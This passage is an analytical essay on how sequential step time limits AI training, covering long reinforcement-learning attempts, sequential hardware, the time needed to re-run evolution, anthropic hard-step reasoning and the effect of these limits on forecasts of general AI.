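Reinforcement learning for language-model agents already involves attempts that take hours. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba models to build whole software repositories from written descriptions. Each update compared 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks. With a model of 122 billion parameters, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average and the longest of the 16 took 2.96 hours. With a model of 2.4 trillion parameters, 61% of tasks had at least one attempt of four hours or more.

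Training the larger model for 48 updates took about 75 hours and raised its score on a repository-building test from 52.5% to 58.5%. Two more conventional schedules took 91 and 135 hours to do the same work. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues used 500 generations of an evolution strategy to teach models an arithmetic puzzle. If scoring each generation took four hours, 500 generations would take 83 days.

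Lengthening attempts slows their production much more than it slows training on them. *Libra* (2026) reports that when attempts grew from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time to produce them rose 95-fold, from 30 seconds to 2,850, while the time for the training step rose only 3.9-fold, from 135 seconds to 527. The training step slowed less because it can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

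Attempts also vary in length. In the coding tasks *Heddle* (2026) measured, the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. *WAR* (2026) notes that adding more workers does not solve this problem, because many sit idle while the last few attempts finish.

A larger population makes the wait longer, since it is more likely to include a very slow member. If durations follow an exponential distribution, the slowest of 16 attempts is expected to take 3.4 times the mean, the slowest of a thousand 7.5 times and the slowest of a million 14.4 times. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the slowest of 16 took only 1.5 times the mean, partly because time limits cut off the longest attempts.

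### Ways to shorten the wait

The simplest remedy is a time limit, like the cap that Salimans and colleagues put on episodes. When time ran out, as it did in about 6% of the smaller model's attempts, Wang and colleagues scored whatever code existed. This gives unfinished work some credit, but it can favor approaches that show results early over slower ones that would end up better. PBT has the same weakness when it compares networks too soon.

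Another option is to start more attempts than necessary and drop the slowest. *DORA* (2026) calls this a compromise, because long attempts can be especially valuable for learning complex reasoning. Training can also be biased toward short attempts when none are dropped. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that short attempts finish first at the start of a run, so a model trained on them might learn a false connection between length and reward. The model's developers generated several batches of attempts before the first update to give the long ones time to finish.

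Many systems now update the model while some attempts are still running. This allowed the 2.4-trillion-parameter model to be updated every 1.6 hours, although most of its tasks took more than four hours. But it also means that some scores come from attempts that an older version of the model began. In the experiments with the smaller model, Wang and colleagues kept this lag to an average of 1 or 1.5 updates. A longer queue of attempts would keep more chips busy but increase the lag.

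Many methods judge an attempt by comparing it with others at the same task, so one slow attempt delays the whole group. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) avoids this delay by learning from a single attempt per task as soon as it finishes. It still has to handle results from outdated versions, which it does by accepting or rejecting whole attempts.

Asynchronous evolution also favors candidates that are quick to test. If one candidate takes an hour to evaluate and another takes four, the first can have several generations of descendants before the second has a score. Running evaluations asynchronously does not make each one shorter, so if each takes four hours and a parent needs a score before it can reproduce, a line of descent can include at most six generations a day.

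Shortening a line of descent in wall-clock time requires parents to reproduce before their full evaluation ends. A learned value model allows this by predicting the final score from an unfinished attempt. A surrogate score replaces the full evaluation with a measure that is faster to compute. Either can be wrong, and people must first collect enough full evaluations to train or check it.

The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of the gain. If surrogate and true scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, selecting on the surrogate yields r times as much progress per generation as selecting on the true score. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.5 that takes two minutes instead of four hours would therefore yield 60 times as much progress per hour. The advantage would shrink as selection favored candidates that score well because of the surrogate's errors, so full evaluations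 would still be needed occasionally.

Dairy breeders, for example, used to wait for the milk records of a bull's daughters before choosing him to father more bulls, but DNA tests now let them choose much earlier. Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues reported in 2016 that the average age of the fathers of American Holstein bulls had fallen from about seven years to less than two and a half.

Faster chips shorten evaluations without changing the scores, but they cost more. Davies and colleagues found that chips with the fastest memory can generate a single text more quickly, while chips with conventional memory generate more total text per dollar and per watt. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates in an idealized calculation that a token generated at top speed costs only about three times the minimum, but notes that the difference can be much larger in practice.

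### Hardware for more sequential training

AI companies have mostly bought hardware for highly parallel training. Gwern Branwen considered the risk of this choice in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* (2024), where he guessed that a data center stops benefiting from more graphics processors at around a million. Such a center would remain useful if training came to rely on searching through many possible solutions, because search is usually easy to split among processors, but training could also become more sequential.

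Branwen described several ways this might happen. A better training algorithm might need far less data but be hard to spread over many machines. New network designs might have to process their input in order even during training. Training might also work best with millions or billions of steps on very small batches, or with examples chosen one at a time based on what the model has just learned, so that large batches would bring little benefit.

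In any of these cases, a few dozen or perhaps a hundred graphics processors might do all the useful work while the rest of the data center sat idle. The best hardware would be a single chip that completes the forward and backward passes of one model as fast as possible. Branwen thought Cerebras's wafer-sized chips came closest. He cited marketing material in which one of them took 28 microseconds per step of a physics calculation, compared with about 2,000 microseconds on a cluster of ordinary processors. The generations in Moreno and colleagues' experiments on a Cerebras chip were nearly as short as the 28-microsecond steps.

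This speed advantage could decide who builds the best model. In Branwen's example, one company trains for half a year on a chip that takes 1 millisecond per step. A competitor whose hardware takes 50 milliseconds per step would need 25 years to run the same number of steps, however many processors it owned. Branwen put the probability of the shift to sequential training below 25%, but thought that a company spending over $100 billion on parallel hardware should spend at least $100 million on insurance against it.

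Reinforcement learning on long tasks is already partly like this, although the slow part is running the model, not calculating gradients. Branwen ruled out chips from Groq because they cannot train models, but chips that only run models could still shorten these steps. In the Libra measurements with 32,000 tokens, generating the attempts and training on them takes 3,377 seconds if done one after the other. Hardware that generated the attempts ten times faster would reduce this to 812 seconds, making the step about four times faster, because training would still take 527 seconds.

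## How long re-running evolution would take

As far as anyone knows, natural selection is the only process that has produced human-level intelligence from scratch. It worked on populations over many generations, so some forecasters treat it as a very large training run and estimate how much computation repeating it would take. No existing computer comes close to providing that much. Even for a computer that could, the total amount of computation doesn't determine how long the run would take.

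### Estimates of the total work

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined whether engineers could create human-level AI by running evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers. Engineers can skip much of life's history, since a computer with electric power does not need the chemistry that gives cells their energy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They counted neurons instead of animals because scoring a candidate would probably mean simulating how its brain develops and learns. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons, and allowing for all other animals raises the total to 10²⁵.

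The computation per neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. Very simple models take about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second, and models that treat groups of neurons together can take a thousand times less. Electrically realistic models take about 1.2 million, and the most detailed take up to 10,000 times more than that. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years, within one year, would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The low end seems to be a mistake, because even the least demanding models they describe would need 10³⁴. Japan's K computer, which they name as the fastest of the time, reached 10¹⁶. At the rate ordinary computers were improving, a century of progress would add about 15 orders of magnitude.

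Cotra calculated her figure, the evolution anchor, by multiplying the time since animals with neurons appeared by the computation they performed per second. They appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time, about the number of nematode worms alive today, and that each performed 10⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would add nearly as much as the worms, but humans did not exist for almost all of that period.

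*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP. This differs from Cotra's figure but matches a later estimate by Ege Erdil, which *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes in a survey of the anchor's critics. Erdil divided the energy Earth takes in each year, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules, by the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. This gives the most computation that could happen on Earth in a year. Erdil then reduced the result because real systems are far less efficient than physics allows and most of the energy does nothing for evolution, and arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

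Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the energy that a human body or brain uses per FLOP. Using the body, their upper bound is 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and their best guess is about 2 × 10³⁷. Using the brain, the figures are 6.1 × 10⁴⁰ and about 9 × 10³⁷. They call the conversion from energy to FLOP weird and possibly flawed. The conversion also depends on how much computation a human brain performs, and estimates range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Another critic proposed simulating every atom in the bodies of ten billion people, multiplied the result by a million to account for everything else, and got 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

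Ahuja and Schmidt also compared the anchor with recent AI. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which by Cotra's figures equals two seconds of evolution. Training Grok 4 equals about 50 seconds. If FLOP alone determined ability, these models would be no more capable than the earliest worms. So the anchor is a poor guide to how much compute gradient descent needs, but it might still be an upper limit on how much general AI needs by any method.

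### Adding the time axis

Cotra multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds, the time evolution took, by 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the amount of computation going on at the same time. The same total of 10⁴¹ FLOP would result for a planet with a thousandth of the animals and a history a thousand times longer. Most of the re-estimates change only the FLOP/s figure. Erdil's 10⁴⁵ FLOP and Ahuja and Schmidt's 10³⁷ FLOP are both totals for about a billion years.

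Shulman and Bostrom accounted for time by assuming that the run must finish within a year. Fitting a billion years into one year requires a billionfold speed-up. Neurons signal one another over milliseconds, so if the simulation advances in steps of one millisecond, the computer must complete each step in one picosecond. Light travels only 0.3 millimeters in that time, so no signal could cross a computer chip within one step.

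Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution contain 10¹⁹ steps of a millisecond. On present hardware, an A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication. At that speed the steps would take 1.4 million years, however many processors shared the work. A circuit built specially for tiny brains could be faster, but even at 10 nanoseconds per step the run would take about 3,200 years. Moreno and colleagues don't expect individual processors to improve much in the foreseeable future, and argue that larger simulations of evolution will have to use more of them. Using more processors would let a simulation include more animals, but wouldn't let it run through more generations in the same time.

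Using physical robots would be slower still. Shulman and Bostrom considered letting simulated creatures control robots, which would avoid the need for a virtual world. They dismissed the idea partly because robots act in real time, so repeating the important developments might take millions of years.

A simulation need not follow every millisecond of every life, however, so we can also count generations without specifying what happens in each. Cotra writes of hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If each lasted a year, there were about 600 million. A one-year run then allows 0.05 seconds per generation for everything, including growing the brains, testing them and choosing the parents. The table also shows a million generations, which would get 32 seconds each in a one-year run.

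| Time per generation | 600 million generations | 1 million generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 1 year | 14 hours |
| 1 second | 19 years | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 1,100 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 68,000 years | 114 years |
| 1 day | 1.6 million years | 2,700 years |

At the rate Moreno and colleagues reached on a wafer-sized chip, 600 million generations would take about nine hours, though their agents had no brains or bodies to simulate. The number of generations is therefore not prohibitive in itself, but the run would take far too long if each generation included a test of intelligence lasting minutes or hours.

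### Which limit comes first

The total computation required is a much bigger obstacle to a literal re-run of evolution than the time its sequential steps take. A machine that performs 10²⁰ FLOP/s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two months, but it would need 32 trillion years to perform the 10⁴¹ FLOP for the re-run. The steps take 1.4 million years in sequence.

The comparison changes if the simulated world has fewer animals. Cotra thinks natural populations are far too large for an efficient search, since their size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed. The next table reduces the population but keeps the 10¹⁶ seconds and the 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal.

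| Animals alive at a time | Total FLOP | Time for the arithmetic | Time for the steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 10⁴¹ | 32 trillion years | 1.4 million years |
| 10¹⁵ | 10³⁵ | 32 million years | 1.4 million years |
| 10¹² | 10³² | 32,000 years | 1.4 million years |
| 10⁹ | 10²⁹ | 32 years | 1.4 million years |
| 10⁶ | 10²⁶ | 12 days | 1.4 million years |

With fewer than about 45 trillion animals, the time needed to run the steps in sequence becomes a tighter limit than the total amount of computation. Simulating a world of a billion worms would take only 200 times the FLOP used to train Grok 4, which larger data centers could supply, but the simulation would still take more than a million years.

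A population this small might need only a few times as many generations. For mutation-only search on OneMax, the minimum number of generations is roughly proportional to 1/ln λ when the population size λ is large. Cutting λ from 10²¹ to 10⁹ therefore raises that minimum only about 2.3 times, while the work per generation falls by a factor of a trillion. Much of the natural population also did little to speed up human evolution. The 10²¹ worms belonged to many species that could not interbreed, so a useful mutation in one of them could not reach the ancestors of humans.

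Rare mutations are the exception, because a smaller population takes more generations to produce them. If intelligence depended on a mutation that arises once in 10¹⁵ births, the mutation would turn up about a million times in every generation of 10²¹ animals. A population of a billion would take a million generations on average to produce it once. Nobody knows whether human intelligence depended on mutations this rare, so nobody knows how far the population could shrink before the number of generations needed rose sharply.

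### Better selection

Engineers would not have to repeat the many inefficiencies that Shulman and Bostrom identify in how natural selection produced intelligence. Selection favored intelligence only where its benefits outweighed drawbacks such as a brain that needed more energy or a longer childhood. In very dangerous environments, animals died before they could benefit from learning. Much selection acted on other traits, including immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving in response. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and could get stuck at local optima that a human designer would notice. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and found no good basis for choosing among these figures.

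Reducing computation does not always save time. Screening out lethal mutations mostly reduces the number of candidates to test in each generation. Selecting directly for intelligence reduces the number of generations, because each one makes more progress. A more accurate test of ability also does this, since, as Cotra notes, survival and reproduction were very noisy measures of an animal's abilities.

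Selective breeding could be much faster than natural selection. A breeder who keeps the best 1% of a population, for a trait with a heritability of 0.5, raises the average by about 1.3 standard deviations per generation. If natural selection raised the relevant traits by an average of 0.002 standard deviations per generation, the breeder would be over 600 times faster. That would be enough to reduce 600 million generations to a million, but only if new mutations kept supplying variation to select from, and at that pace they might not.

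MacKay's model of recombination suggests that a million generations could be more than enough. The human genome holds about six billion bits (750 megabytes). If each bit contributed separately to fitness, a population with random genomes would perfect all of them in about 190,000 generations, so the amount of information in the genome is no reason to expect hundreds of millions. But the genes that build a brain do not contribute separately. For example, selection could not improve the use of memory in planning before memory existed. Sequences of improvements that depend on earlier ones set a minimum number of generations that stronger selection cannot remove, and we have no estimate of how long these sequences are.

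Ahuja and Schmidt considered shortening the run directly by cutting out the periods in which little happened, but they could not find a principled way to choose them. Many things may have changed in a period without affecting intelligence, and a change that looked irrelevant may have prepared the way for a later one. They had the same problem with using a smaller Earth, which would have fewer habitats and fewer mutations.

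### Shorter lives and later starting points

Shulman and Bostrom expect that a good test could establish an animal's competence with much less computation than simulating its whole life. Short tests would also reduce the time the run takes. If a million generations must fit into one year, each can last 32 seconds. At 4.5 microseconds per millisecond step, the simulation runs about 220 times faster than real life, so 32 seconds cover two hours of an animal's experience. Testing animals over a full year of experience would take 1.6 days per generation, and the run would last about 4,500 years.

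Two hours might be enough to select for good vision or movement, but it is less likely to be enough to select for the ability to master a new skill over months. For this reason, Cotra thought that some training episodes might have to last for subjective years. Coarser time steps would shorten the running time, since an artificial network does not have to imitate neurons millisecond by millisecond. A network that makes one forward pass per subjective second, at 500 passes a second, would process 4.4 hours of experience in 32 seconds.

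The run could also start later than evolution did. Cotra's evolution anchor starts from something like a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil argued that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years. At 20 years per generation, that period contains 500,000 generations, so a one-year run could spend 63 seconds on each. Simulating the whole period in that year would still mean running 10 million times faster than real time. Each one-millisecond step of the simulation would have to be computed in a tenth of a nanosecond, which is less than one clock cycle of an A100.

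This saving assumes that engineers already have the equivalent of an ape's brain to start from. They do have language models, which know far more than apes about some things but lack some of apes' other abilities. Training these models took relatively few sequential steps. GPT-3, for example, learned from 300 billion tokens in roughly 100,000 updates. Each update used a gradient, whereas natural selection acts only through the survival and reproduction of whole animals. Evolution strategies have since improved trained models in as few as 500 generations. These results are the best evidence that AI developers need far fewer than 600 million generations, although no one knows how many an evolutionary method would need to get from a current model to general AI.

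Starting later does not guarantee that a path to general AI exists from the chosen starting point. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises the more basic problem that we don't know how to specify a set of designs that contains general AI and that a computer could search efficiently. Evolution's search included brains with elaborate feedback connections and brains whose structure changes during life. If a simulation could not represent the right designs, adding animals or generations would not help. The evolution anchor is therefore an upper limit only if the search could, in principle, find what evolution found.

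### Simulating the environment

The FLOP estimates above mostly cover brains, but re-running evolution would also require simulating an environment for the animals to act in. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that Cotra's figure is too low for this reason, but was unsure by how much. Running the video game Minecraft takes around 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while a detailed simulation of the entire Earth could be far beyond any supercomputer.

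In a forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, a commenter responded that using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s to simulate the environment would hardly change a total of 10²⁵. That would be enough for a fast graphics card, with about 10¹² FLOP/s, for every 10-by-10-meter square of the Earth's surface. Giving each worm a graphics card would raise the total by about seven orders of magnitude, but the commenter doubted that worms needed one. Sempere replied that the squares could not be simulated independently because creatures and objects move between them.

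Cotra had expected environments to need relatively little computation. In an appendix quoted in the same discussion, she noted that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves. Shulman and Bostrom also doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. Worlds of abstract problems, such as proving theorems or playing simple games, might select for reasoning more directly and would need much less computation.

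Simulating an environment can take relatively few FLOP and still be slow. Ahuja and Schmidt give figures for an atmospheric simulation on the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer. Running its hardware for a billion years would add only 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP. But the simulation took 1,518 seconds to calculate one day of weather, about 57 times faster than real time. At that speed, a billion years of weather would take 17.6 million years. Newer computers and coarser models are faster, but each step of the weather still depends on the one before.

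Other animals make the environment more sequential. If they hunt, cooperate and compete with one another, the simulation has to update them together, and a processor handling one group may have to wait for the processors handling the others. One participant in the forum discussion gave this as a reason such training would be less parallelizable. Another conceded that delays would make a full re-run take at least dozens of years. Spread over 600 million generations, that allows only a second or two per generation, so the estimate is optimistic unless each generation's tests are very short.

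Theorem-proving and similar tasks would avoid most of these delays, since a program can check many answers quickly and independently. But such tasks differ greatly from the conditions under which intelligence is known to have evolved, which weakens the argument that a search as large as evolution's should succeed.

### Parallel brains and a sequential history

In another online debate, about Amdahl's law and AI, one participant argued that sequential limits should not hold AI back much, because brains are intelligent and far more parallel than any computer. The participant added that a sequential machine can easily run a parallel algorithm by doing its operations in turn, while a parallel machine is often slow at running a sequential algorithm.

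Another participant answered that a brain at work corresponds to running a trained model, and that the process that produced brains was a long sequence of generations. The first writer replied that people also learn throughout their lives, using the same parallel brain, and that the genome is too small to contain more than a little of what an adult knows. On this view, most of the training happens within one lifetime, not over evolutionary history.

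The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much work it took to find that information, just as a short password can take years to guess. A genome of six billion bits might include a learning algorithm that took hundreds of millions of generations to find, and an animal without that algorithm might learn very little from a lifetime of experience. The brain's parallel structure is therefore weak evidence about how many generations a search for it would need.

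If researchers found the learning algorithm some other way, for instance by studying brains, they would not need to repeat the evolutionary search. They would only need to run a lifetime of learning, which is also sequential but would take years rather than millennia. In an example from *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a simulated brain that runs ten times faster than a real one gets through 30 years of learning in three.

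### How many planets tried

Everything so far assumes that a second run of evolution would produce intelligence again, which Earth's history does not establish. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, everyone who asks about the origin of intelligence lives on a planet where it evolved. We can therefore see how long evolution took on Earth, but not on how many other planets it ran as long without producing intelligence.

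Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. A room number of ten or less is certain after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favors hypotheses with more people. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you see your room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

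The self-indication assumption strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that the assumption would outweigh almost any evidence to the contrary, which some people will see as a reason to reject it. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the conclusion depends on details of Earth's history.

Suppose that evolving intelligence required several hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking five locks within an hour, when the expected times range from 36 seconds to 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks each take roughly a quarter to a third of an hour, because anyone who spent longer on one of them ran out of time. We can therefore infer almost nothing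 about how difficult a hard step was from how long it took on Earth.

The number of hard steps is easier to estimate. In Hanson's model, the steps are spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, and the time left after the last step is about as long as the gap between steps. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and at most one since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six million years ago.

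This model also implies a trade-off between running time and the number of planets. The chance that a planet completes n hard steps in time t grows approximately as tⁿ. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Hanson's estimates of about six hard steps and one advanced civilization for every 10²⁰ planets. To have a good chance of success, a simulation could then run 10²⁰ planets at once for as long as Earth's history, or one planet for about 2,200 times as long (10^(20/6)). Based on Cotra's figure, simulating the many planets would take 10⁶¹ FLOP, and simulating the single planet would take about 2 × 10⁴⁴. In a reply to Erdil, the AI researcher John Schulman made the general point that running many independent computations and picking one is much less useful than running one of them for longer.

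The single history would have to be about five million times as long with three hard steps, and about 46 times as long with twelve. These figures are rough because the tⁿ rule becomes less accurate as success becomes likely. Erdil concluded that selection effects would probably add no more than six orders of magnitude to the anchor. They would add nothing if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last 10 million years, because hard steps in this model are typically hundreds of millions of years apart.

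Several animals evolved intelligence independently, which is further evidence about how hard it is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive intelligence on separate branches. We would find intelligence among our own ancestors however unlikely it was to evolve, but this selection effect does not guarantee that we would find it in octopuses. The path from simple nervous systems to these abilities therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck.

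Shulman and Bostrom add two qualifications. An octopus's brain may work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence. Also, all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so their success doesn't show how hard neurons were to evolve. Engineers who start from working artificial networks may be able to skip that step, unless real neurons do something important that the artificial ones leave out.

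## What sequential limits do to forecasts of general AI

Many forecasts of general AI compare two amounts of computation. One is the FLOP that training it would take, which falls as researchers find more efficient algorithms. The other is the FLOP that the largest developer can afford for a single run, which rises as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. The forecast date is the first year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount. If the requirement is now K times too large and the gap shrinks by a factor of a each year, the wait is

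ln K / ln a

years. Cotra's forecast follows this pattern, with a range of values for the requirement.

### A second condition

A developer with enough FLOP still could not use a method that takes a thousand years. Let D be the sequential depth of the run in steps, t the time per step, and L the longest run that a developer would accept. The run must also satisfy

D × t ≤ L.

The forecast date is then the first year in which both conditions hold. Faster hardware reduces t, better algorithms can reduce D, and a more patient developer can accept a larger L. Buying more chips helps only until extra chips no longer shorten each step.

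The table shows how long it takes to close gaps of different sizes at two rates of growth. The first, 3.6 times a year, is the recent growth in training compute according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The second, 1.2 times a year, is an assumed rate for the speed of a step.

| Gap | Compute grows 3.6 times a year | Step speed grows 1.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 years | 13 years |
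| 1,000 | 5.4 years | 38 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 years | 76 years |

If a method falls short a thousandfold on both conditions, the forecast date is 38 years away rather than 5.4. The assumed rate may be optimistic. The earlier estimate was that each generation of chips writes a single text 26% to 44% faster. If a generation lasts two years, that is a speedup of 12% to 20% a year, and at 12% the wait is about 60 years. Algorithms could shorten the wait considerably. For example, if they reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.5 each year, on top of the assumed hardware speedup, the thousandfold gap would close in 12 years.

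### The record of Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates the required FLOP in six ways. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and the three neural-network anchors a combined 65%. The neural-network anchors scale up current designs until they use about as much computation as a human brain. Their median requirements range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether it has improved.

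The resulting forecast centered on the 2050s. By 2026 that looked about twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year, a 200% improvement. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more directly. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier had become an easy task.

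Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she left out the growth in the length of training runs. She expected effective compute, which counts both extra FLOP and better use of them, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because compute alone grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms contributed another factor of 3.0. Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at the expected rate and about 12 years at the actual rate. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 update of the model by Tom Davidson, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

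The choice of anchors mattered much less. Keeping only the anchor based on a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The error in the forecast date is therefore little evidence for or against the evolution anchor.

### The longest useful training run

Longer runs help with both conditions because they allow more FLOP and more steps. According to Epoch AI, training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. That growth accounts for roughly a third of the increase in training compute since 2018.

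Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training but commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L produces effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Together these give a g of 1.4 per year, so the best run lasts 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and its median date for reaching the limit is May 2027.

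If longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the 3.6-fold annual growth in compute, growth without that factor is about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing a thousandfold gap would take 7.3 years instead of 5.4. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, which would restore the growth in FLOP but not in the number of successive steps.

Building data centers also takes time. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and completion, which would move a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The delay mainly slows growth in a company's total stock of chips. The company can still enlarge its biggest training run for a while by giving it a greater share of those chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute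 was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### Which forecasts a sequential limit changes

Present training methods are far from meeting the second condition. A run of 200,000 steps in three months spends 39 seconds on each step, while the latency limit for a large network was about 3.6 milliseconds. About 10,000 times as many steps could therefore fit in the same time. If the minimum number of steps grows as the fourth root of total work, a run with a thousand times as much work needs fewer than six times as many steps. Adding a limit on depth therefore hardly changes a forecast that extends present methods by a few orders of magnitude.

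Sequential limits constrain reinforcement learning on long tasks more tightly. If each update has to wait four hours for the model's attempts, about 1,600 updates fit into nine months. A method that needed 10,000 updates would take 4.6 years, and at the assumed 1.2-fold annual improvement, the run would take ten years to come down to nine months. Overlapping the attempts with the updates, as some systems already do, would shorten these times.

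Re-running evolution is the extreme case. The next table compares a literal re-run with the largest known training run, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and with a nine-month limit. It uses the earlier figure of 1.4 million years for the sequential steps.

| Requirement | Shortfall | Improvement per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP for 10²¹ animals | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6-fold | 26 years |
| The same, with constant budgets | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.35-fold | 110 years |
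| FLOP for a billion animals | 200 | 3.6-fold | 4 years |
| Steps in sequence | 1.9 million | 1.2-fold (assumed) | 79 years |

For the full population, either the FLOP requirement or the sequential step requirement could be the last to be met. Budgets cannot keep growing fast enough for 26 years, and if only chip prices improve, the FLOP requirement will take longer to meet than the step requirement. For a billion animals, the forecast depends almost entirely on the steps. A forecaster who shrinks the population to save FLOP but leaves the length of the history unchanged would be wrong by about 75 years if the step speed improved as assumed.

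The effect on an overall forecast depends on how much weight it gives such methods. If all of the evolution anchor's 10% falls after the median date, delaying it by 50 years leaves the median unchanged. If all of it falls before the median, the new median would be the date by which the other methods reach 56% of their own probability. In either case, the date by which the forecaster is 95% confident that general AI will have arrived can move by decades, because slow methods then account for much of the remaining probability.

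Sequential limits could also affect Cotra's long-horizon neural-network anchor, to which she gave 15% weight, because its training episodes might last for subjective years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that such long horizons are unlikely to be necessary, because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. But its evidence is the length of tasks that models can complete, which may differ from the length of the episodes used to train them.

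### Forecasts made in 2026

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a more specific extrapolation using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The measure is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. This length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend holds, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete research projects that take experts several months.

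The philosopher Toby Ord, however, told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) in July that general AI could easily be more than a decade away.

A forecast that extrapolates task length has no separate condition for FLOP or sequential steps. The trend already reflects how long recent models trained, so a sequential limit would make the forecast too optimistic only if later progress needed much longer chains of steps, for example if models had to learn from tasks lasting weeks. The forecast could also be too pessimistic if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

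### When AI improves AI

In each round of automated AI research, AI systems find an improvement, test it and put the better system to work on the next one. The rounds resemble generations, and the systems working in parallel resemble a population. A larger population can test more ideas per round, but work that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether this process could sustain itself without additional chips. Economists usually model it with an equation for the quality of AI software, A:

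dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

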